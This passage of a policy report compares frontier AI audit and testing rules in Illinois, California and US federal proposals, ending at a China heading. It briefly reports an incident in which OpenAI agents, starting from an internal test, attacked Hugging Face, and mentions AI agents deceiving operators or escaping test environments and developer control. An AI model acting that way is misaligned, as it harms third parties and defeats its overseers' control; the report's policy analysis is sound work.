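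There is no public sign that Attorney General Bonta has sued any developer under SB 53. The first official figures on how the law is working should come in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start reporting to the legislature each year on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must start annual reports on whistleblowers. Both sets of reports will contain only anonymised totals.

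## Illinois and California: bring in outside auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which California and New York decided against. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In September California passed two laws about auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

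| Law | What it makes compulsory | What it leaves optional | Key date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit of every large frontier developer, with a public report | Any new test of a model | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | The state must write criteria for recognising expert verifiers | Whether a developer uses one | 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells audits of compliance with state law on AI must register | Whether a developer commissions an audit | 1 January 2029 |

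### What the Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's SB 53, including its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and its definition of catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies the act covers. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

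From January 2027, developers must publish transparency reports on new models, but they don't need a safety framework until 1 January 2028, when the audit duty also begins. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first audit reports may not appear until 2029.

The audit covers one section of the Act, which contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, report on new models, send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to examine them.

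Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before releasing any new model, it will test whether a version with the refusals removed helps with biological weapons. The auditor can ask for the test records, check their dates against the release date, and compare the full results with the published summary. If the developer tested only the public version, the auditor should report a deviation and explain the reasons for it.

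The auditor does not have to run any tests, although the Washington Examiner's headline suggests that the models are audited. The auditor's recommendations cover only how the developer can improve its compliance. If the framework promises only a short multiple-choice quiz on virology and the developer runs it, the auditor can report full compliance without commenting on whether the quiz was any good.

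The ban on misleading statements might require an auditor to do more. If a developer claims that its model poses little biological risk and the quiz is its only evidence, the auditor has to consider whether the claim is misleading. The auditor might want to test the model, but the Act gives it a right to "materials", which does not clearly include the model. The EU's code requires companies to give outside evaluators the same access to the model as their own staff.

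The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. This may be the most useful part of the audit, because it could uncover problems that no test of a model would reveal. For instance, an auditor might find that the head of safety can object to a release but not delay it.

### Who can be the auditor, and who reads the report

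The developer chooses its own auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm could probably qualify by hiring specialists. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

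The ban on financial interests is narrower than the EU code's test of independence, which also excludes evaluators that depend on the company financially. A firm that earned 80% of its income from one developer would probably fail the EU's test but might pass in Illinois, because the Act expressly allows developers to pay their auditors and does not limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. The auditor has to describe any conflicts of interest among its staff, so readers of the report can at least judge those.

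The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets and dangerous information, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to justify a critical finding months later or have a colleague check it.

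The auditor gives its report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version, which is roughly what anyone can find online. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives unredacted reports that the public never sees. The Illinois Act exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature must have expected officials to occasionally get one, perhaps in a lawsuit.

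If the auditor's report is critical, the Act doesn't require the developer to fix the problems, and the state cannot stop a release. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, and the attorney general could use the published report as evidence. The maximum penalty, which also applies to skipping the audit, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for such companies and might not be far above the cost of a thorough audit, so publicity is probably the stronger reason to comply.

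Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own rules, but only if the federal law requires equivalent independent audits. A federal law that only required incident reporting would therefore not exempt a developer from the audit, unless Congress overrode the state law.

### California's optional verifiers

SB 813 creates the category of "independent verification organisation", an auditor the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which Governor Newsom approved on 9 September. California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for recognition and the procedure for suspending a verifier. Applicants must describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, so a verifier may test models directly. Illinois does not require its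 auditors to do this.

News reports have made the law sound stronger than it is. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, reports that the state must certify verifiers by January 2028 and that these can test frontier models before release. The law requires the agency to have its criteria ready by then, but sets no date for recognising anyone. The agency must also consider how well an applicant assesses a model "in operation", which could mean after release, though the law doesn't stop verifiers from testing earlier. McNerney said in his office's own announcement that the law established third-party evaluations, but the same announcement calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework".

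An early version of the bill gave developers a strong incentive to take part. Private organisations would have certified models, and if a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The injured person would have had to overturn that presumption to win. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. A developer could probably have shown the court its audit anyway, so the legal advantage is slight. Verification does not exempt a developer from SB 53, and the state does not endorse the models that verifiers assess.

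Legislators also dropped a plan for the state to set its own safety standards. A mid-2026 version of the bill would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for AI systems, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final law instead has the agency identify existing standards, with advice from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology best, but they will be advising on standards used to check their own employers.

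The law may still matter if other rules rely on it. A state that requires audits, or an insurer that wants evidence of safety, could tell developers to use a verifier that California recognises. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, and a draft federal bill would license verifiers to audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### A register of people who sell audits

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering. This is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An organisation that only measures what a model can do probably doesn't have to register, because it isn't auditing a company's controls.

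It is less clear whether AB 1405 covers the Illinois audit. Auditors must list the California laws they work under, so "state law" presumably means California law. But SB 53 requires almost the same framework as Illinois does, so an auditor who checks it for Illinois is also checking controls that California requires. An auditor working for a Californian developer would be wise to register.

Registration shows only that an auditor has filed its details and paid a fee. The more important part of the law is its rules on conduct. Registered auditors may not:

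- audit a client if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence;
- check their own work, such as a control they designed for the client;
- assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job with the client that involved responsibility for the subject of the audit;
- let staff negotiate a job with the client while they are working on its audit.

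An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law has no such waiting period. This is a significant omission because AI companies recruit heavily from the small group of people who know how to test their models, and an auditor who hopes to be hired by a client has a reason to be lenient.

Under AB 1405, the auditor must tell the client what it did not assess and where it lacked access or evidence. Readers of a clean audit need this information, but the Illinois law does not expressly require it. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the client, though, and neither the public nor the state has a right to see it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules on reports and independence instead of the law's. The agency can remove other auditors from the register for breaking the law and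 refer them to the attorney general.

### How far financial audit is a precedent

The main argument for compulsory audits is that developers should not assess their own work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders could not properly examine the internal tests on which OpenAI based its defence. An Illinois auditor could have read them and would have had to report whether OpenAI had substantially complied. OpenAI could still have disagreed, but someone outside the company would also have seen the evidence and judged whether it met the rule.

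Supporters also compare AI audits to financial audits. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public hearings. Investors rely on accounts they cannot check themselves, much as the public relies on developers' claims about their models.

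The comparison with financial auditing is imperfect because financial auditors apply accounting standards that the company did not write, whereas the Illinois auditor applies the developer's own framework. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those cover how to conduct an audit and don't set a safe limit on a model's virology knowledge.

The history of financial audit also shows the risk of having clients pay their auditors. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Illinois has no such inspector for AI auditors. California's agency may investigate reports of misconduct but does not have to carry out routine inspections.

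Compulsory audits could also give developers more reason to promise little, since an auditor will find breaches that outsiders would miss. New York's requirement for detail may offset this incentive, because a developer that publishes one framework for all three states will give its Illinois auditor something specific to check.

### Whether there are enough independent auditors

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the draft of AB 1405 as "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, Citizen Portal reports. BABL AI, which sells AI audits and so had a commercial interest in official recognition for auditors, supported the bill. The final version starts two years later than earlier drafts proposed, which gives the field some time to develop standards.

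A shortage of auditors is a weaker objection to Illinois's law than to a general audit duty, because few companies are large enough to be covered. Epoch AI estimates that only OpenAI and xAI had trained models above the threshold by May 2026. The true number of developers is probably higher, but even ten would need only ten audits a year. The AI Office invited 20 organisations to its July workshop on outside evaluators. Testing a model and auditing a company require different skills, so that number is only a rough guide to the supply of auditors, but it suggests that a handful of audits is feasible. Unlike the EU's code, Illinois's law has no exemption for developers that cannot find an auditor, so they have a reason to help the field grow.

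Independence is the harder problem. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack using about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to the article on McNerney's website. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. The credits are not evidence that METR softened its findings, and its report that some 700 agents had joined the attack reflected poorly on OpenAI. But an investigator that cannot afford such work on its own depends on the developer's willingness to help.

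The field's small size makes this worse. The people best able to judge a developer's tests are often those who have already run tests for it, and AB 1405 bars them from auditing their own work. A developer that hires most of the good evaluators to test its models could have to choose between auditors who know less about frontier AI and auditors who work for its competitors.

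## The US federal government: voluntary testing and bills to require it

No federal statute requires AI developers to evaluate frontier models, but the US government tests many of the leading models before release with their developers' consent. President Trump has so far extended this voluntary approach, with an executive order in June 2026 and an agreement with six companies in September. Members of Congress from both parties want mandatory audits or reviews, and several of their bills would also override some or all of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

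### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". Its main work, testing models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, has stayed largely the same, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware).

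CAISI announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The five companies do not include Meta, although Tom's Hardware describes them as every major American frontier lab.

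The agreements let CAISI test models before public release and assess them again afterwards. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, gives regular feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Testers may need secret information to judge, for example, whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon.

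By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. That total may include several evaluations of the same model and tests done after release, so it does not show how many models CAISI tested before release.

CAISI cannot order a developer to fix a problem or postpone a launch. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits, and developers have fixed problems that CAISI found. But NIST's announcement does not commit any developer to submit every model, or commit CAISI to publish its findings.

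The arrangement also depends on good relations between the companies and the administration. In spring 2026 the administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, although he had given up his shares to take the post. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after the company refused to loosen its rules on autonomous weapons, and the two sides were in court. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement, so such a dispute does not necessarily end the cooperation, but no law requires either side to continue it. CAISI has no permanent legal basis, and a future Commerce Secretary could close it.

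### The executive order of June 2026

The day before CAISI announced its new agreements, news outlets reported that the White House was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release. The trigger was Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company first gave it only to selected partners, to let them fix their systems.

Participation is voluntary under the order that Trump eventually signed. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text and did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China, Fortune (2026) reports. He signed a version with a 30-day limit on 2 June, without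 a ceremony.

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the procedure:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
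2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early to promote secure innovation and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

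Everything after the first step depends on the developer's consent. The order also states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. The government's access could begin as early as 30 January, three months before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over the model three days before its partners got it would still be within the order's terms. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, suggests 20 business days for most risks.

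The order covers only cyber ability. A model that could guide a novice through building a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not become a covered frontier model, so any government test of it would have to come through CAISI. The order does not mention CAISI, even though the Commerce Department had designated it the industry's main point of contact in government. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, are in charge. NIST's director only has to be consulted, and BGR Group notes that the May draft left the Commerce Department out of the consultations.

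The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers the choice of an intelligence agency significant. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them, and outsiders cannot comment on them as they usually can on federal standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give an unreleased model to an agency whose job includes spying on their governments.

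Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a published hacking test can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, and it may teach attackers something. But the government could publish its rules for handling a model and for responding to a bad result without revealing any of the questions.

The executive order sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that these companies might still be at a disadvantage in bidding for government contracts or seeking early access to other firms' models as trusted partners. Ropes & Gray adds that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined.

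### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they took about that long. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day the administration went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A later CBS News report said the framework remained unpublished on 10 September, and it is unclear whether the administration has released any of it since.

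Outsiders therefore cannot tell which companies have joined, how much time the NSA gets in practice, or whether a developer promises to do anything if the NSA finds a serious problem. Legislators have little evidence for judging whether the voluntary system works.

The government can also put pressure on developers outside the framework. In June it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls, Fortune reports. It then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. The framework's voluntary status is less reassuring to a developer thinking of refusing access, since the administration has shown that it can stop a release. But export controls are a poor substitute for an evaluation law, because they don't require anyone to test a model and developers can't know in advance which results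 would lead to a restriction.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

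- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or access systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

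The list of signatories differs from CAISI's list of partners. Meta signed the accord but has no announced testing agreement with CAISI, while Microsoft has an agreement but its chief executive attended the event without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord mentions an outside "auditor or evaluator", but the work it describes is an audit of whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). As in Illinois, a company could pass the audit even if its tests are weak. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). None of its four layers includes a report to the government or the public.

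The accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A signatory could make the promise binding on itself by including the outside auditor in the safety framework it publishes under California's law, but it is not required to. The accord may matter more in Congress, because the signatories accept in it that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law. They will find it harder to argue that compulsory outside audits are unworkable.

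### What the bills would require

The main proposals in Congress differ most in who would examine a model and what could stop its release:

| Proposal | Who would test or assess | When | What could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The developer, a yearly auditor and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | Developer's report by release; verifier's report at least every six months | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
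| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Before release, for 30 days plus a possible 30 more | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations, in general |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | Government and outside testers, with independent audits | Continuously | Not yet decided |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer and registered outside evaluators | Regularly | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
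| AI Kill Switch Act | No testing duty among its main provisions | After an incident | An order from the Homeland Security Department |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and a September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no further action. The bill uses the same compute threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, but sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

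The spending test would cover some companies that California's law mostly exempts. A start-up with $60 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in spending would count as large under the federal bill, but it would be exempt from most of SB 53 because that law's size test is based only on whether annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

The compute threshold may cause more trouble, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below the EU's threshold.

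Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report by the time it released a new model, with the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Large developers would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they had followed it, much as in Illinois. Unlike under the state laws, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days, which could make it harder for a company to comply by promising very little. The framework would also have to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess its models against the developer's own risk thresholds. The wording seems to imply that there is a third party, though a developer might dispute that it creates a duty to hire one.

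### Judging whether the safeguards are enough

Under the bill, each very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. This is the bill's most important difference from the Illinois law, under which an auditor judges only whether the developer kept its own rules. The verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to list deficiencies and recommend corrections. Its work would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

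The bill does not clearly require verifiers to run their own tests of a model, though they clearly could. Applicants for a licence must describe the benchmarks and methods they would use, and developers must give verifiers access to their systems. The Under Secretary would also write minimum requirements for assessments, which could include tests.

Verifiers would have to judge adequacy by whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is clear but may allow a lot of risk. If a verifier put a model's benefits at $100 billion and its chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster at 1%, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and on a simple calculation the model would pass. Nobody could estimate the benefits or the risk with much confidence, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

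The developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it, which creates a conflict of interest. To offset this, the bill would take away a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. That gives verifiers a reason to report problems, and perhaps to report too many. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, would also review each year whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

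A verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could challenge an order at a hearing and in court. The maximum penalty would be $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order and $1 million per violation per day for most other breaches, so a company that went 100 days without commissioning its audit could owe $100 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, with no rule that each day counts separately.

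These orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might prevent the administration from using export controls as it did against Mythos 5, but the administration could argue that it was acting for another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign adversaries.

If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due in late August, and the frameworks and first audits by March 2028. Very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so their deadline would probably be in autumn 2028 or later.

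The bill has changed a good deal since Obernolte and Trahan published a draft in June. That draft had a single tier, for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and had CAISI license verifiers, according to a summary from Trahan's office. It would also have written CAISI into law with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

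On 19 November Trahan published a summary of another version of the bill. It would expand the reporting of safety incidents and set new disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build new models with few people involved). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan had not released the bill's text by 26 November.

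### Government review before release

The American AI Security Act would come closest to a licence. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after substantial changes, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a broader range than the benchmark in Trump's order covers.

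If a developer submitted a model on 1 April, the NSA would have until 1 May to review it, or 31 May with an extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from a review that never ends, but it also makes the bill's effectiveness depend on the NSA's staffing. If several companies submitted models in the same month, some models could be released before their reviews were finished.

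Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The argument is persuasive for weapons, where the knowledge needed is often classified, but less so for other risks. An aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee suggested dividing the work. National security experts would test whether a model could help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside groups might be better placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

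The aide was explaining a framework that Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published on 7 October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones, with stricter review for systems that show dangerous capabilities or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. Government and outside testers would then test models "continuously", and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards.

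Because a public body would write the standard, developers could not lower it by weakening their own frameworks. But the proposal has no legislative text, and the penalties are undecided. Its success would depend on NIST writing good standards for tests that researchers are still developing. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a more modest bill by Republican Senator Todd Young that would establish CAISI in law and have it develop voluntary testing standards.

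Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has also proposed a NIST-led testing process in his SAFE AI Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further by banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Who could stop a model

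Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill to members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models for serious risks and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

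Anthropic's draft would make it harder to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act would. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an order and defend it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic, which has had two models taken off the market, has an obvious interest in that rule, but other developers would presumably also prefer a single agency and a judge to export controls imposed without warning.

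The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would govern how companies and the government respond to AI incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

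The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, which began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model. The bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems offered to third parties. Excluding tests makes sense because red teamers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and companies would otherwise have to report every successful test. But the exclusion should probably apply only while the behaviour stays inside the test. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by counting any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, whether or not it causes harm. It excludes tests only from its separate category for models that deceive their developers.

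### The fight over state law

Congress can override, or "pre-empt", state laws, and the Trump administration has wanted it to do so for AI since 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt at pre-emption, in the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

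Trump then signed an order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous (Lennett 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). The order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. By June 2026 this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

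The June draft of the federal bill would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use the models. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), critics of this pre-emption clause included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, while two technology trade associations supported the draft. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling", ArcaMax reports. States can add stricter rules to a federal floor but not to a ceiling.

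The July text narrowed the ban to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower ban and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to Capitol Releases. But the three state laws on frontier AI cover these same subjects, and the sponsors' summary names all three laws as targets. The summary mentions no expiry date.

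It is unclear whether the ban would displace existing state laws, because it forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that a duty it created in 2025 is not new. If the ban did displace those laws and a court ruled against the federal reporting duties, developers could end up without either set of duties, unless Congress had made the ban depend on the federal ones.

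Supporters of pre-emption have a fair point about duplication. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gives them 72 hours, and each new state law could add another deadline and regulator. For most duties, however, a company can follow the strictest rule everywhere, and only a few companies are large enough to face all of them. The more serious question is who would update the rules. California passed its law in 2025 and by August 2026 was already considering extending it to models still in testing. If federal law set a ceiling on state rules, that decision would belong to Congress, which has yet to pass any frontier AI law. Federal officials could update details by regulation but could not add a new kind of duty.

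Trahan's November summary switches to a floor, under which stricter state laws would survive and weaker ones would not. A floor is easy to apply to deadlines but harder to apply to laws that differ in kind. For example, New York can fine a company $3 million for a repeat violation, while the July bill allows $1 million a day, so New York's penalty is higher only if the breach lasts less than three days. Courts would have to decide which law is more protective, perhaps one provision at a time.

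### What the new majorities can do

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, and is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

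Democrats will need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to pass. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Republicans Obernolte, Lawler and Moran have each sponsored one of the bills. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the attempt to freeze state laws, has said he would like to see a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, but he also wants a federal standard to address the "patchwork" of state laws. Before the election, a plausible bargain was compulsory audits in exchange for pre-emption of state laws. Democrats now have less reason to offer pre-emption, and Republicans may see little reason to accept audits without it.

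Congressional committees can investigate without the president's signature. They could subpoena the unpublished framework and ask CAISI and the NSA how many models they tested before release, what they found and whether companies acted on the findings. The administration would probably refuse to make the classified parts public, but members of the intelligence committees could see them in private. Trump will still control the order and the agreements with CAISI.

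Any current bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed before then, but it was still in committee on 26 November, and none of the bills compared here appears to have had a floor vote by the start of December. Crowell & Moring says Congress may restrict exports of AI chips in the remaining weeks.

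States may move faster, as Lau and colleagues expect. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. If some of those states pass frontier AI laws, a federal ceiling on state rules will become harder to enact, because more members of Congress would have to vote to override their own states' laws.

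## China: tests with pass marks before public release

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to assess the chatbot's safety and file the chatbot with the internet regulator. The technical standard for that assessment sets numerical pass marks, which no other regime does. For example, at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of test questions must be free of 31 listed risks. Most of these risks are kinds of content, such as subversion, discrimination and defamation. The list barely covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, which the EU's code and the US state laws focus on.

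### Which services have to file

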